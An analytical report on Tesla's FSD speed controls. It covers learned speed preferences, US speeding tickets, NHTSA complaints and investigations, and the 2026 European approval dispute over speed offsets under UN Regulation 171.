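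The dispute seems to be mainly about what FSD is. People who think of it as an unfinished robotaxi see a speed setting as a leftover that delays the finished product, while people who think of it as a driver-assist system see the setting as something the supervising driver needs. Until Tesla takes responsibility for the speed, the second view fits the car people are driving.

### Learning from interventions

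Tesla plans to replace the setting with software that learns the driver's preferences. In July 2026, Musk said a future release would remember drivers' interventions and match individual preferences for speed, lanes and parking, among other things. EVANNEX imagines the car recording each time the driver presses the accelerator because it is too slow, or slows it down because it is too fast, and gradually learning how that person drives. Tesla has not described the method in such detail.

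In one small example from version 15, the car stops slowing for a speed camera after the driver has twice overridden it there, Nedelea and Schock report. The rule is simple and applies to one place, so a driver who knows it can predict its effect. It is also an odd preference to start with, because slowing for a camera is mainly useful to a car that is otherwise exceeding the limit, and the driver can teach it to exceed the limit at the camera too.

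General speed preferences are harder to infer because drivers rarely give a reason when they intervene. A driver might press the accelerator because the car is always too slow, or because a lorry is close behind. Version 14.3.8 lets drivers choose a reason on the screen after taking over, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026). But one of the choices, "Preference", could refer to the speed, the lane or the braking. Rolling the wheel from Standard to Chill is just as ambiguous, since that changes both the speed and the choice of lane.

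The pedals could also bias what the car learns. Imagine a driver who wants 70 mph, in a car that does 65 on ten occasions and 75 on ten others. The accelerator is an easy correction, so the driver uses it on eight of the ten slow occasions. Braking ends the assistance, so the driver brakes on only four of the fast ones. Software that averages these corrections gets

(8 × 5 − 4 × 5) / 12 = 1.7 mph

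and concludes that the driver wants to go 1.7 mph faster, although the car's average speed was already right. Software that stored the speed the driver settled on would avoid this mistake. After a press of the brake, though, it would have to take that speed from manual driving, and people do not always want an assisted car to drive as they do.

The predictability of the car's speed depends heavily on how widely the system applies what it learns. Suppose the driver repeatedly pushes the car to 50 mph on a wide road near home with a 45 mph limit. If the system applies this only to that road, the driver will soon expect 50 there and can rely on the usual behaviour everywhere else. If it learns to exceed 45 mph limits by 5 mph for this driver, the car may do 50 on a narrow road in another town, where the driver has never corrected it and has no reason to expect that speed. But a system that never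 generalizes would be little use on an unfamiliar road.

Tesla could make either kind of learning easier to follow by showing the driver the learned speed as a number before the car adopts it. The car could display "Always do 50 here?" and let the driver refuse, or keep a list of learned speeds that the driver can edit. Otherwise, an FSD driver, like those who tried the learning Porsche system, would have to remember past interventions to understand the car's present speed. EVANNEX expects version 15's network, which has roughly ten times as many parameters, to make personal learning reliable. The larger network may choose speeds better, but that would not by itself help the driver predict them.

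Tesla would also have to keep learned speed preferences stable when it replaces the network. If "5 over on this road" is a stored number, an update can preserve it. If the preference instead adjusts how the network interprets a scene, retraining could change the resulting speed even if the driver's habits and the car's record of them stay the same. When several people share a car, Tesla could link learned speeds to each person's driver profile, as it does with the chosen speed profile, but this would work only if the car has the right person selected.

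A car can learn a driver's preferences and still obey a maximum speed. It could learn that the driver likes 68 mph on one stretch and 63 on another, while never exceeding the 70 that the driver has set. Without a maximum, the car must do something the driver dislikes before it can learn. That may be acceptable on an empty freeway, but a driver who wants to pass a new school at 20 mph needs the car to do so the first time.

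## Complaints, speeding tickets and investigations in the United States, 2025 to 2026

If a car using FSD passes a school at 30 mph in a 20 mph zone, the person in the driver's seat gets the ticket. American regulators and police have been clear that the driver is responsible, and this didn't change when Tesla removed the setting that let drivers choose a maximum speed. Whether drivers should be able to set the speed they are responsible for is still an open question.

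### Who answers for the speed

States enforce traffic law against drivers, while NHTSA regulates vehicles and can press a manufacturer to fix a defect. When NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation of FSD in October 2025, it wrote that the driver of a Level 2 car remains "fully responsible at all times for driving the vehicle", which includes obeying traffic law.

The Colorado State Patrol tells drivers that officers will cite them for violations "even when automation features are engaged". It expects drivers to stay able to take control, and holds them responsible if they are distracted, ignore alerts or fail to take over when they should. This is police guidance rather than a court ruling, and other states have their own traffic laws.

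A jury in a crash lawsuit can divide the blame, as the Key Largo jury did when it assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the fault, but a speeding ticket goes only to the driver and covers the full amount over the limit.

### Two tickets

On 21 July 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. Carscoops' *Tesla Driver Caught At 64 In A 45* (2026) describes body-camera footage in which the driver said "I wasn't driving", blamed Autopilot and demanded a supervisor. The officer told him, "You're in charge," and he received a speeding citation. According to KOSI 101 (2026), the officer also pointed out that the car has no driver's license. Electrek reported that the department published the video with a warning that drivers remain legally responsible when using adaptive cruise control, lane centring or full self-driving.

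The driver said "Autopilot", and nobody has established which system was on, though Electrek treats the stop as an FSD case and blames the missing speed setting. He could have obeyed the limit with either system. In Autopilot he could have lowered the set speed to 45, and in version 14 of FSD he could have rolled the scroll wheel to Sloth, the profile that stays under the limit, or pressed the brake and driven himself. The stop is therefore poor evidence about the removed setting, though it is good evidence of how police apply the law.

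The other ticket, also from July 2026, has a clearer link to FSD, but it was apparently issued in Quebec, so it is not evidence about US law. In Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket*, editor Fred Lambert describes demonstrating FSD to two passengers. Less than two minutes after he turned it on, an officer's radar clocked the car at up to 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Lambert says he was using the Standard profile and not pressing the accelerator. His dashcam recording supports his claim about the accelerator but does not show which profile was active.

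Lambert accepts that he has to pay the ticket, but he complains that he would once have set an offset of 15 km/h, which would have kept the car to about 65 km/h. At a gentle acceleration of 1 m/s², a car gets from 65 to 78 km/h in less than four seconds, so a driver talking to passengers could easily miss the change. He says the offset setting now only triggers a warning, and he wants Tesla to let owners use it as a limit again.

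He could have stayed legal by choosing Sloth, but he finds it too slow. With the old setting at 65, he would still have been speeding, but by less. The size of a violation matters to drivers. One reader commented that fines in his area are much higher starting at 10 mph over the limit, so he keeps to 5 over. A driver can choose that margin when the setting is a number, but not when it is a style called Standard.

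If Lambert's car accepted only percentages, as US cars did after the 2023 recall, using an offset would also have been a little less simple than he suggests. A margin of 15 km/h in a 50 km/h zone is 30 per cent, which would allow 130 km/h on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To keep the margin at 15 km/h, he would have had to adjust the setting as he changed roads.

### What owners told the regulator

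Owners began complaining to NHTSA within weeks of the change. vindecoder.site's *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2025) reproduces a complaint from the agency's public database, which an owner filed on 22 October 2025, the day after an incident. The owner had just received an update and could no longer use the scroll wheel to set the speed or correct a wrong limit. The owner wrote that the detected limit sometimes dropped from 55 to 25 mph in the middle of a highway, and that the car slowed at once in front of traffic that did not expect it.

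This owner had also been unhappy with the old design because, according to the complaint, the car often ignored the percentage offset and went much faster or slower than it allowed. If that is right, bringing back the offset would not be enough unless the software also followed it.

Another Model Y owner, whose complaint vindecoder.site also reproduces, wrote on 27 October that version 14.1.3 "feels unsafe" because Standard no longer accepted a maximum offset. The owner described frequent speeding on highways and aggressive lane changes to pass slower cars.

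The most sweeping complaint, *NHTSA Complaint #11701831* from Texas, alleges that version 14 routinely exceeds limits by 5 to 20 mph, even in school zones and roadworks, and that the driver can correct this only by disengaging. But the owner had stayed on version 13.2.9 to avoid the change, so the complaint summarizes what other people had reported online. It also overlooks Sloth. The same page lists a more specific complaint from another Model 3 owner, whose car accelerated to 76 mph in a 55 mph zone while in Standard.

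NHTSA does not verify complaints before publishing them. Even if every complaint were accurate, they could not show how often FSD speeds, because they provide neither the total number of speeding incidents nor the number of miles driven on version 14. Most drivers who notice their car speeding never report it to a regulator, while an online discussion can prompt many people to complain about the same thing in one week.

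The complaints show that some owners noticed the missing setting immediately and considered it a safety problem. They also include software versions, speeds and speed limits that an investigator could compare with Tesla's logs.

### The traffic-law investigation

NHTSA opened its investigation of traffic violations under FSD on 7 October 2025, the day Tesla began releasing version 14. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The agency started with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Given the date, those first reports cannot have been about the removal of the speed setting.

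Most of the reported incidents concern intersections. In six crashes, a Tesla on FSD entered an intersection against a red light and collided with another vehicle. Some of the cars had come to a complete stop before entering. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. Other drivers reported that FSD turned into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or went straight from a turn-only lane.

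NHTSA repeats in the opening document that the driver is responsible, but a driver can be fully liable for a violation that a defect in the car made hard to prevent. The agency is investigating whether some of FSD's actions "forestall the driver's supervision when they are unexpectedly performed". For each kind of violation, it is asking what warning the driver had and how much time there was to respond.

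On 3 December 2025, NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla a detailed request for information. By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports that might be relevant. The request defines the alleged defect as responding to traffic signals, signs or lane markings in a way that may break the law, or failing to give the driver adequate warning. It lists four kinds of violation:

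- running red lights
- entering oncoming lanes or driving the wrong way
- using the wrong lane
- disobeying signals, signs or markings at railway crossings

Speeding is not on the list. NHTSA could read its definition to include speed limit signs, since they are traffic signs, and it said in October that it might consider other violations if it found evidence of them. But its questions about signs concern lane use, wrong-way driving and railway crossings. Its list of 62 complaints also includes none of the owners' complaints described above, although most of those have lower reference numbers than the last one on the list and so had probably arrived in time to be included. As of that request, speed control was in practice not part of the alleged defect.

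Tesla's answers could still help settle how often things go wrong. NHTSA asked for the miles driven each month with FSD engaged, a figure missing from the complaints, and for Tesla's assessment of whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time.

The answers were due on 19 January 2026, but Tesla repeatedly asked for more time. NHTSA (2026) first moved the deadline for the mileage data to 23 February. Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to Asianet Newsable. These were keyword matches, many of them unrelated to any violation. Electrek (2026) reported a further extension, to 9 March, for crash data such as video. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 20 March, gave Tesla until 17 April to finish its accounts of individual crashes.

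NHTSA does not appear to have upgraded or closed the case by December 2026, so it is apparently still at the first stage, a preliminary evaluation. The next stage is an engineering analysis, which FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) describes as required before a recall can proceed. A separate investigation, into FSD in poor visibility, reached that stage in March 2026.

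### Mad Max and the Robotaxis

On 24 October 2025, NHTSA said it was seeking information from Tesla about speed in Mad Max, the fastest profile, which the company had just introduced, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). Drivers had reported on social media that cars in this profile could exceed the speed limit. The agency added that the person behind the wheel is responsible for "complying with all traffic safety laws", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

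This was an inquiry rather than a formal defect investigation, and NHTSA has not announced a result. Six weeks later, the agency asked Tesla for the software version and map data in use at each incident in the traffic-law case, but not for the speed profile. Without the profile, it would be hard to tell whether cars break traffic laws more often in Mad Max than in Chill.

On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis, which have no supervising driver, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and counts four incidents, none of them a crash. The petition's evidence is three videos from social media. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, puts the deadline for granting or rejecting the petition at about 21 January 2027. Only a grant would start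 an investigation. The allegation resembles Magid's school-zone run, except that Magid was supervising the car and could be held responsible.

### Does responsibility require control?

Lambert argues that "responsibility runs both ways", and that if Tesla wants him to be accountable for the speed, it should let him set it. His argument reflects the familiar principle that it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they could neither foresee nor influence. Standard limits the driver's ability to do either, because it has no stated top speed and the driver cannot cap the speed.

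Lambert directs his argument at Tesla, and it depends on how much influence a supervising driver should have over the car's speed. He does not claim that the principle excuses drivers from speeding tickets, and it does not. A driver who can brake has some influence over the speed, which is enough for the police to issue a ticket.

Defenders of the profiles argue that the brake pedal gives drivers enough control, that the driver chose the profile, and that a human driver would have been speeding too. A sudden drop in the speed limit is a good test of all three arguments. Suppose a car in Standard is doing 60 mph on a highway when the road enters a town and the limit falls from 55 to 35 mph.

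The brake certainly works. At a comfortable 2 m/s², slowing from 60 to 35 mph takes this much road:

distance = (26.8² − 15.6²) / (2 × 2) = 119 metres

A person driving manually would start to brake about 119 metres before the sign. The supervising driver reaches that point without knowing whether the car will slow down by itself. If she waits two more seconds to find out, she has 65 metres left and must either brake firmly, at about 3.6 m/s², or pass the sign at 48 mph. The problem is the wait, which a maximum speed setting would not remove. A version 13 driver with the maximum still at 60 would have been unsure for the same two seconds.

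After passing the 35 mph sign, a version 13 driver could lower the maximum speed to 35 and let the car drive through town. In version 14, braking cancels FSD, and when the driver turns it back on in Standard, the car chooses the speed again. The driver can select Sloth, but Sloth stays under the limit that the car has detected. If the car missed the sign and still has 55 stored, no profile is sure to hold it to 35, and the driver would have to drive through town manually.

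Speeding builds up over seconds and shows on the speedometer, unlike a lurch through a red light, so a driver who watches the speed can usually brake in time to avoid a ticket. The brake gives her enough control to justify the fine, but not enough to use the assistance at a speed she is willing to take responsibility for.

The Model Y owner reported the opposite mistake, in which the car slows for a drop in the speed limit that does not exist. Braking cannot correct this, so the driver has to press the accelerator, and may have to hold it down until the car detects the right limit.

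The reply that the driver chose the profile is strongest for Mad Max. Tesla describes it as faster than Hurry, so anyone who selects it should expect the car to speed. Even a driver in Standard knows that Sloth was available and that it is the only profile in which Tesla promises to stay under the limit. She has accepted some risk of speeding, but not any particular amount. With an offset of 10 per cent, she could have calculated a maximum of 60.5 mph before the sign and 38.5 mph after it, provided the car read the sign correctly. Standard gives her no way to calculate a maximum, and Magid's school-zone run suggests that its behaviour on the highway is a poor guide to its behaviour in town.

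Only some drivers slow down late, as the Porsche commuters showed. A car that imitates them will speed past the sign even when its owner would have slowed down, and she will get the ticket. If FSD passes the sign too fast, it may still be no more dangerous than the drivers around it, because many of them would do the same.

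## Europe's rule on driver-set speed and the dispute over Tesla's system, 2024 to December 2026

In the United States, Tesla can send new driving software to customers without asking a regulator first. In Europe, an authority has to approve a driver-assist system before anyone can use it on public roads, as Electrek (2026) noted when FSD received its first European approval. European officials therefore had to judge how the car chooses its speed before customers drove it. The written rule for this entitles drivers to set a maximum speed, which US owners of FSD can no longer do. It also forbids a standing margin above the speed limit, a setting Tesla offered in the European version.

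### A maximum from the driver or from the sign

*UN Regulation No 171* took effect on 22 September 2024. Paragraph 5.3.7.4 of the original text requires the car to continuously display the speed limit it has detected and manufacturers to give the driver a way to set a maximum speed. The system must stay within the "current maximum speed", which can come only from the driver's setting or the detected limit. The US version of FSD would not meet these requirements because its drivers cannot set a maximum speed.

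Suppose a driver sets 90 km/h on a road with a limit of 100:

| Change in the detected limit | New maximum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From 100 to 120 | 90 | The driver's setting is below both limits |
| From 100 to 80 | 80 | The new limit is below the current maximum |
| From 80 back to 100 | Depends on the car | The text has no specific rule for this case |

In the last row, once the limit has dropped to 80, the maximum comes from the sign rather than the driver. When the limit returns to 100, the car could go back to 90, rise to 100 or stay at 80. UNECE leaves this to the manufacturer, which must document the behaviour and demonstrate it to the approval authority. A driver who chose 90 because a passenger felt carsick may have to set it again after every village, and can't know whether this is necessary without having learned how that particular car behaves.

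The rule does not stop a driver from setting a maximum above the speed limit. Where the limit is 100, a driver who sets 110 gets at least a visual signal when the car passes 100. If the limit then falls to 80, the maximum also falls to 80, and the driver has to raise it again to keep speeding. A setting below the limit, by contrast, can last for a whole trip. The system may not assist above the country's highest speed limit.

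A default offset would remove the need to ask again. When the limit dropped from 100 to 80, a 10 per cent offset would set the maximum at 88, and a 50 per cent offset would set it at 120. UNECE rules this out by stating that the system "shall not enable the driver to set a default offset" above the detected limit. The ban has no minimum size, so it covers a 10 per cent offset as well as a 50 per cent one. Manufacturers may allow for technical tolerances such as speedometer error, but must declare these to the authority.

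Manufacturers may let drivers confirm or reject any change in the maximum before it takes effect, but this fits poorly with the requirement that the maximum fall automatically when the speed limit does. If drivers can reject the reduction, they can keep the old maximum by pressing a button once. They would still have to decide at each sign, which a default offset does not require.

### An exemption for new technology

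Tesla could not get an ordinary approval for FSD. According to Traficom, European law already allowed similar systems that required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, as well as hands-free systems on motorways. FSD also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on other roads. Traficom adds that the law does not fully fit an end-to-end system, which works as a single unit rather than as separate functions.

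Tesla therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, which allows exemptions for new technology. The manufacturer must show that the technology is at least as safe and as clean as the current rules require. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, which is valid at first only in its own country. Other member states can recognise it immediately or wait until member states vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles on whether to authorise it across the EU.

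The vote also affects other carmakers. If the exemption is approved, the European Commission has to adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects that to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology.

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, granted FSD provisional approval on 10 April 2026. It said the European software "differs substantially" from the US version and that other carmakers held similar approvals. Ford had used Article 39 for BlueCruise, its hands-free system, and BMW had approval for hands-free motorway driving with lane changes. RDW also stressed that a car with FSD is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

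The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an independent non-profit organisation in Brussels, objected to the procedure within three weeks. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC complains that an unelected committee in a closed meeting could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads, based on one national approval. On the same day, it wrote to the Commission asking for an open process (*Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, 2026). The objection has some force because the committee would be using a procedure designed for individual products to decide on a change that ends up in the rules for everyone.

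### Two ways to go faster than the sign

European Teslas do not have the US speed profiles. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, describes two functions that Tesla offers instead. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car's speed to the flow of traffic, and Speed Offset lets the driver set a margin above the speed limit.

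Traficom describes the first function more narrowly, saying that the car adapts to other traffic if the limit it has detected is uncertain or inaccurate. This departs from the UN rule, in which a maximum can come from the driver or the detected limit but not from other cars.

The function makes sense when the car has missed a sign. Suppose the map still lists a limit of 50 km/h on a road where the limit is now 80, and everyone is driving at 80. Matching the traffic is then legal, and keeping to 50 would hold up the cars behind. But if the limit really is 50, the other drivers are speeding, and the car has to distinguish this case from the first. Traficom points out that speeding is very common in Finland.

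Speed Offset is easier to calculate. Until November 2026, drivers could set it as high as 50 per cent. The table compares the top speeds allowed under that limit and under the later cap of 10 per cent. The stopping distances are based on a one-second delay before the brakes act, followed by firm braking at 7 m/s².

| Detected limit | Offset | Top speed | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | None | 30 km/h | 13 metres |
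| 30 km/h | 10 per cent | 33 km/h | 15 metres |
| 30 km/h | 50 per cent | 45 km/h | 24 metres |
| 50 km/h | None | 50 km/h | 28 metres |
| 50 km/h | 10 per cent | 55 km/h | 32 metres |
| 50 km/h | 50 per cent | 75 km/h | 52 metres |

If a pedestrian steps out 13.3 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops just in time. At 33 km/h, it hits the pedestrian at about 18 km/h. At 45 km/h, it travels 12.5 metres before the brakes act and hits the pedestrian at about 43 km/h.

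These are upper limits. Traficom explains that the car keeps adapting its speed to the situation rather than holding the higher speed continuously, as cruise control would. As with the maximum in version 13, the driver can work out the highest speed the system will allow but not the speed at which the car will actually travel.

### Why allow an offset at all?

Traficom reported two justifications in June 2026, while it was still assessing the system. The first was that the driver needs some flexibility when the car reads too low a limit, because the car could otherwise go too slowly for the situation. Tesla also argued that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers exceed it.

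An offset is a poor fix for misread signs because the driver has to choose it without knowing which way the next error will go. If the car reads an 80 km/h road as 50, an offset of 50 per cent allows 75, which is close to the limit. If it reads a 30 km/h zone as 50, the same offset also allows 75, which is two and a half times the limit. Under the UN rule, the driver could instead correct both errors by setting a maximum of 80 on the first road and 30 in the second.

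The regulation gives the traffic argument some support, since UNECE also wants systems to aim to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic. But it wants them to do so in an "appropriate safety-oriented way", and nothing in the text raises the maximum speed for that purpose. Driving at 50 km/h in a 50 km/h zone may annoy the drivers behind, whether or not the system is in use.

Tesla's broader defence is that the human driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time, according to InsideEVs. Claims Journal (2026) reports a similar argument from an Estonian official, who said that speeding remained a concern but that the country had approved FSD because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility.

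The regulation's rules on lane changes and other manoeuvres partly support Tesla's position. The system must be designed to follow national traffic rules when it starts a manoeuvre itself, but when the driver starts one, it only assists and does not ensure that the manoeuvre is legal. By analogy, a driver who sets an offset has chosen to speed, and the car is only helping. The analogy weakens over time because a driver starts each lane change separately and can look at the road first, whereas an offset set on a motorway in the morning still applies in a 30 km/h zone in the afternoon, where the driver may not have thought about it.

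The Swedish Transport Administration, the country's road authority, recommended in April that the committee vote against FSD unless Tesla resolved its objection to speeding, and its view had not changed by June, Just Auto reported. A spokesperson understood that Sweden would vote in favour only if Tesla removed the function. A separate body, the Swedish Transport Agency, represents Sweden on the committee and casts its vote. The Agency raised concerns with Tesla and RDW but said in June that it was still working out a national position.

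Traficom also worried that a driver could choose an offset that made the car go exceptionally fast for its surroundings, the conditions or the other people on the road, and that a system based on deep learning may struggle with situations it has not been trained for.

### Did Tesla have permission?

In September 2026, ETSC argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the offset is illegal, and called on the Commission and the member states to reject both speed functions. According to *Spor o Tesla FSD v Evropě sílí* (2026), a Týden.cz report based on Reuters, ETSC said Tesla had not asked for an exemption from the UN rule that would let the offset exceed speed limits.

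If that is right, it is a serious problem for the offset, because Article 39 exempts a system only from the requirements that the approval covers. Everything else must comply with the ordinary rule. Traficom's account supports that reading, since it lists the contextual speed setting as a departure from the law but presents the offset as similar to what drivers can already do with cruise control.

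The comparison with cruise control does not settle the matter. Drivers can set ordinary cruise control above the limit, but they choose one speed and have to change it when the limit changes. Speed Offset automatically applies the same margin to each new limit, which on the plain wording of the rule is a default offset. RDW evidently concluded that FSD as a whole met the applicable requirements, but the public statements do not explain how it interpreted this paragraph of the rule.

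ETSC's legal case is therefore stronger than the general complaint that FSD helps people speed, which could be made about any car. But its consequence is narrower, because Tesla could resolve it by removing the function, and the rest of the system could still win approval.

### The evidence that FSD is safe enough

Article 39 requires equivalent safety, so RDW needed a baseline for FSD. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a debate in the Dutch parliament in June 2026, RDW says it compared data from test vehicles using FSD in Europe with data from recent Teslas without FSD that comply with European safety rules.

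RDW also ran more than 1,000 tests of its own, spending over 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million km of European driving with FSD. It checked how Tesla had collected its data, and RDW's experts reviewed the statistics. It concluded that FSD is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems, citing the system's strict monitoring of the driver.

After the approval, nearly 40,000 Teslas drove about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW has raised the required reporting from yearly to monthly for the time being. The record is reassuring about frequent failures, but the distance is too short to reveal much about rare ones. If road deaths occur about five times in every billion kilometres, human drivers would average 0.12 deaths over the same distance, so a system no safer than they are would probably also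 have recorded none. The distance also averages only about 600 km per car. Drivers may still be watching closely at that point, and UNECE is concerned that they will supervise less as they come to trust the system.

Tesla publishes its own studies in *Article 39*, its dashboard for the European approval, and acknowledges an important weakness in them. Drivers decide when to turn FSD on, and their choice may depend on the time of day, the light and how complicated the road is. Such selection effects can make a system look much safer than it is.

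Imagine that cars crash 0.2 times per million km on motorways and once per million km in towns, with or without FSD. Drivers do 80 per cent of their FSD distance on motorways, but only 40 per cent of their manual distance. The overall rates are then

FSD = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 crashes per million km

manual = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.68 crashes per million km

In this example, FSD appears to cut crashes by 47 per cent although it has prevented none. Comparing motorways with motorways and towns with towns removes the error, and Tesla separates its results by type of road. Differences within each type could still bias the comparison, for instance if drivers turn FSD off before a difficult junction. Tesla also had cars drive fixed routes in six European cities, so that drivers did not choose the roads. Tesla says this only partly solves the problem, because planned test drives differ from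 ordinary use by a whole fleet.

A dispute about Tesla's figures reached the Dutch government in June. Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW and Swedish regulators its own published safety statistics, which independent researchers described as misleading marketing (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). RDW denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

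Both sides may be partly right, since Tesla could have provided unsound promotional statistics while RDW based its decision on European data that it had checked. Outsiders cannot easily verify this, because RDW says it cannot always share details that manufacturers consider commercially sensitive. Greece's transport ministry accused Tesla of citing "data from the other side of the Atlantic". InsideEVs reports that the ministry still concluded that FSD should lead to a very significant drop in accidents.

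ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* asks for public evidence that FSD adds to the safety that Europe's mandatory crash-avoidance systems already provide, and that it does not create new risks. The letter says independent research has found no added safety benefit from this kind of assistance, and it cites the US investigations and footage from Dutch roads. ETSC's demand is a reasonable reply to RDW's claim that correct use contributes to road safety, but as a test for approval it is stricter than the equivalence Article 39 requires.

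Traficom took a middle position. Its overall view of FSD was positive, and it said the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver and reacts faster in many situations. But it had doubts about drivers taking back control. A driver with hands in their lap first has to reach for a steering wheel that may be turning, while watching the traffic, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. Traficom also asked how FSD would overtake on Finnish two-way roads, where bends and hills block the view.

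None of this evidence measures the effect of the offset separately. A fleet's crash record combines drivers who never exceed the limit with others who let the car exceed it by 50 per cent, so the average could be good even if the second group's record is bad. Týden.cz reports that Musk has said delaying approval of FSD will lead to deaths. Even if he is right about the system as a whole, that is a poor argument for keeping the offset, since Tesla could remove it with a software update without losing the benefits of automatic braking or better lane keeping.

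### A road test in Belgium

Belgium had recognised the Dutch approval by June. In the autumn, testers there found FSD speeding and trying to pass cyclists illegally (Carscoops, *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally*, 2026).

Whether speeding is a fault of the software depends on the offset. With the offset at 50 per cent, a car doing 42 km/h in a 30 km/h zone is within the maximum its driver has allowed. With the offset at zero, the same speed would mean that the car had misread the limit, followed faster traffic or exceeded its own maximum. Regulators could prevent the first case by capping the offset, but the others would need better software. A cap would not prevent an illegal attempt to pass a cyclist, which has nothing to do with the speed setting.

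### What changed in November

German officials called the name Full Self-Driving misleading, and the transport ministry was concerned that the system let cars exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent. Germany offered to vote for approval if Tesla changed the name and capped the offset at 10 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026).

Tesla changed the system's name first. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October the company renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe but kept the old name in the United States. UNECE advises manufacturers not to market Level 2 systems with terms that national authorities consider misleading, so the regulation supported Germany's objection.

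On 3 November, RDW approved the speed changes. Tesla had requested them itself, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. 凤凰网 lists three:

- The highest offset falls from 50 to 10 per cent.
- The offset returns to zero each time the driver starts the car.
- Other speed-related functions are off by default.

RDW confirmed on its website that it had approved changes to the system and that the new name would appear on the car's display and in the manual. 凤凰网 reports that RDW found the changes would not harm how the system works and saw no need to amend the original approval.

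The reset probably improves predictability more than the cap does. The car's top speed at the start of every trip is now the limit shown on its screen, unless the driver changes it, so someone who borrows the car no longer inherits the owner's 50 per cent setting. The EU's speed warnings also come back on at each start, for much the same reason. Contextual Max Speed seems likely to start switched off too, in which case the speed of other traffic will not raise the maximum until the driver turns that function on.

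The cap weakens Tesla's earlier justification. On an 80 km/h road that the car reads as 50, a 10 per cent offset allows only 55, so it hardly helps when the car misreads a limit. Drivers can press the accelerator instead. Tesla was willing to accept the cap in return for votes, which suggests the wide margin was more a convenience than a necessity.

The legal question is now harder to answer, because an offset that disappears when the driver next starts the car looks less like a default but still works as one during a trip. A driver who sets a 10 per cent offset on leaving home gets 88 km/h where the limit is 80 and 33 where it is 30, without being asked again. Under UNECE's text, the maximum would drop to 80 and then 30.

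### The countries line up

Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, a week after RDW accepted the changes (EconoTimes, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*, 2026). Traficom had said in June that the committee's discussions might lead to changes in the system's features. The timing suggests that the lower cap helped, though Traficom's questions about steering and overtaking were separate from speed. Traficom had also been in no hurry, because only about 6,500 cars in Finland, 0.24 per cent of passenger cars in use, had suitable hardware.

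Ten member states had approved the system before Finland did. EU-wide authorisation needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Italy promised its support after its deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, spoke to Musk, although it had not approved the system at home. France, one of the countries that had worried about speeding, will also vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), dated 4 December. Italy, France and Germany together have nearly half the EU's population.

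The committee discussed the system at two meetings without voting, and its next meeting was postponed from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December (Faisal, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed the 15 December date (The Star, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). The draft agenda mentions a possible formal vote for the first time. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, also treats a vote on the 15th as possible rather than certain.

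Tesla may have to change the system again before then. According to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026), the Commission has confirmed that Tesla must meet further conditions, including changes that affect safety, before EU-wide approval. Support from the largest countries makes approval likely if the committee votes, but a country that recognises the Dutch approval at home does not have to vote for EU-wide approval in Brussels.

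### Slower in America, faster in Europe

In the United States, Magid and other owners want a numeric speed setting in FSD so that they can keep the car below the speed it would choose. But in Europe, ETSC and the Swedish Transport Administration object to a numeric setting that lets drivers take the car above the legal limit.

Most of the difference comes from what the car does when the driver sets nothing. The American software can exceed the speed limit in most profiles, so a maximum set by the driver usually slows the car down. The European version starts from the detected limit, so an offset can only let the car go faster than that.

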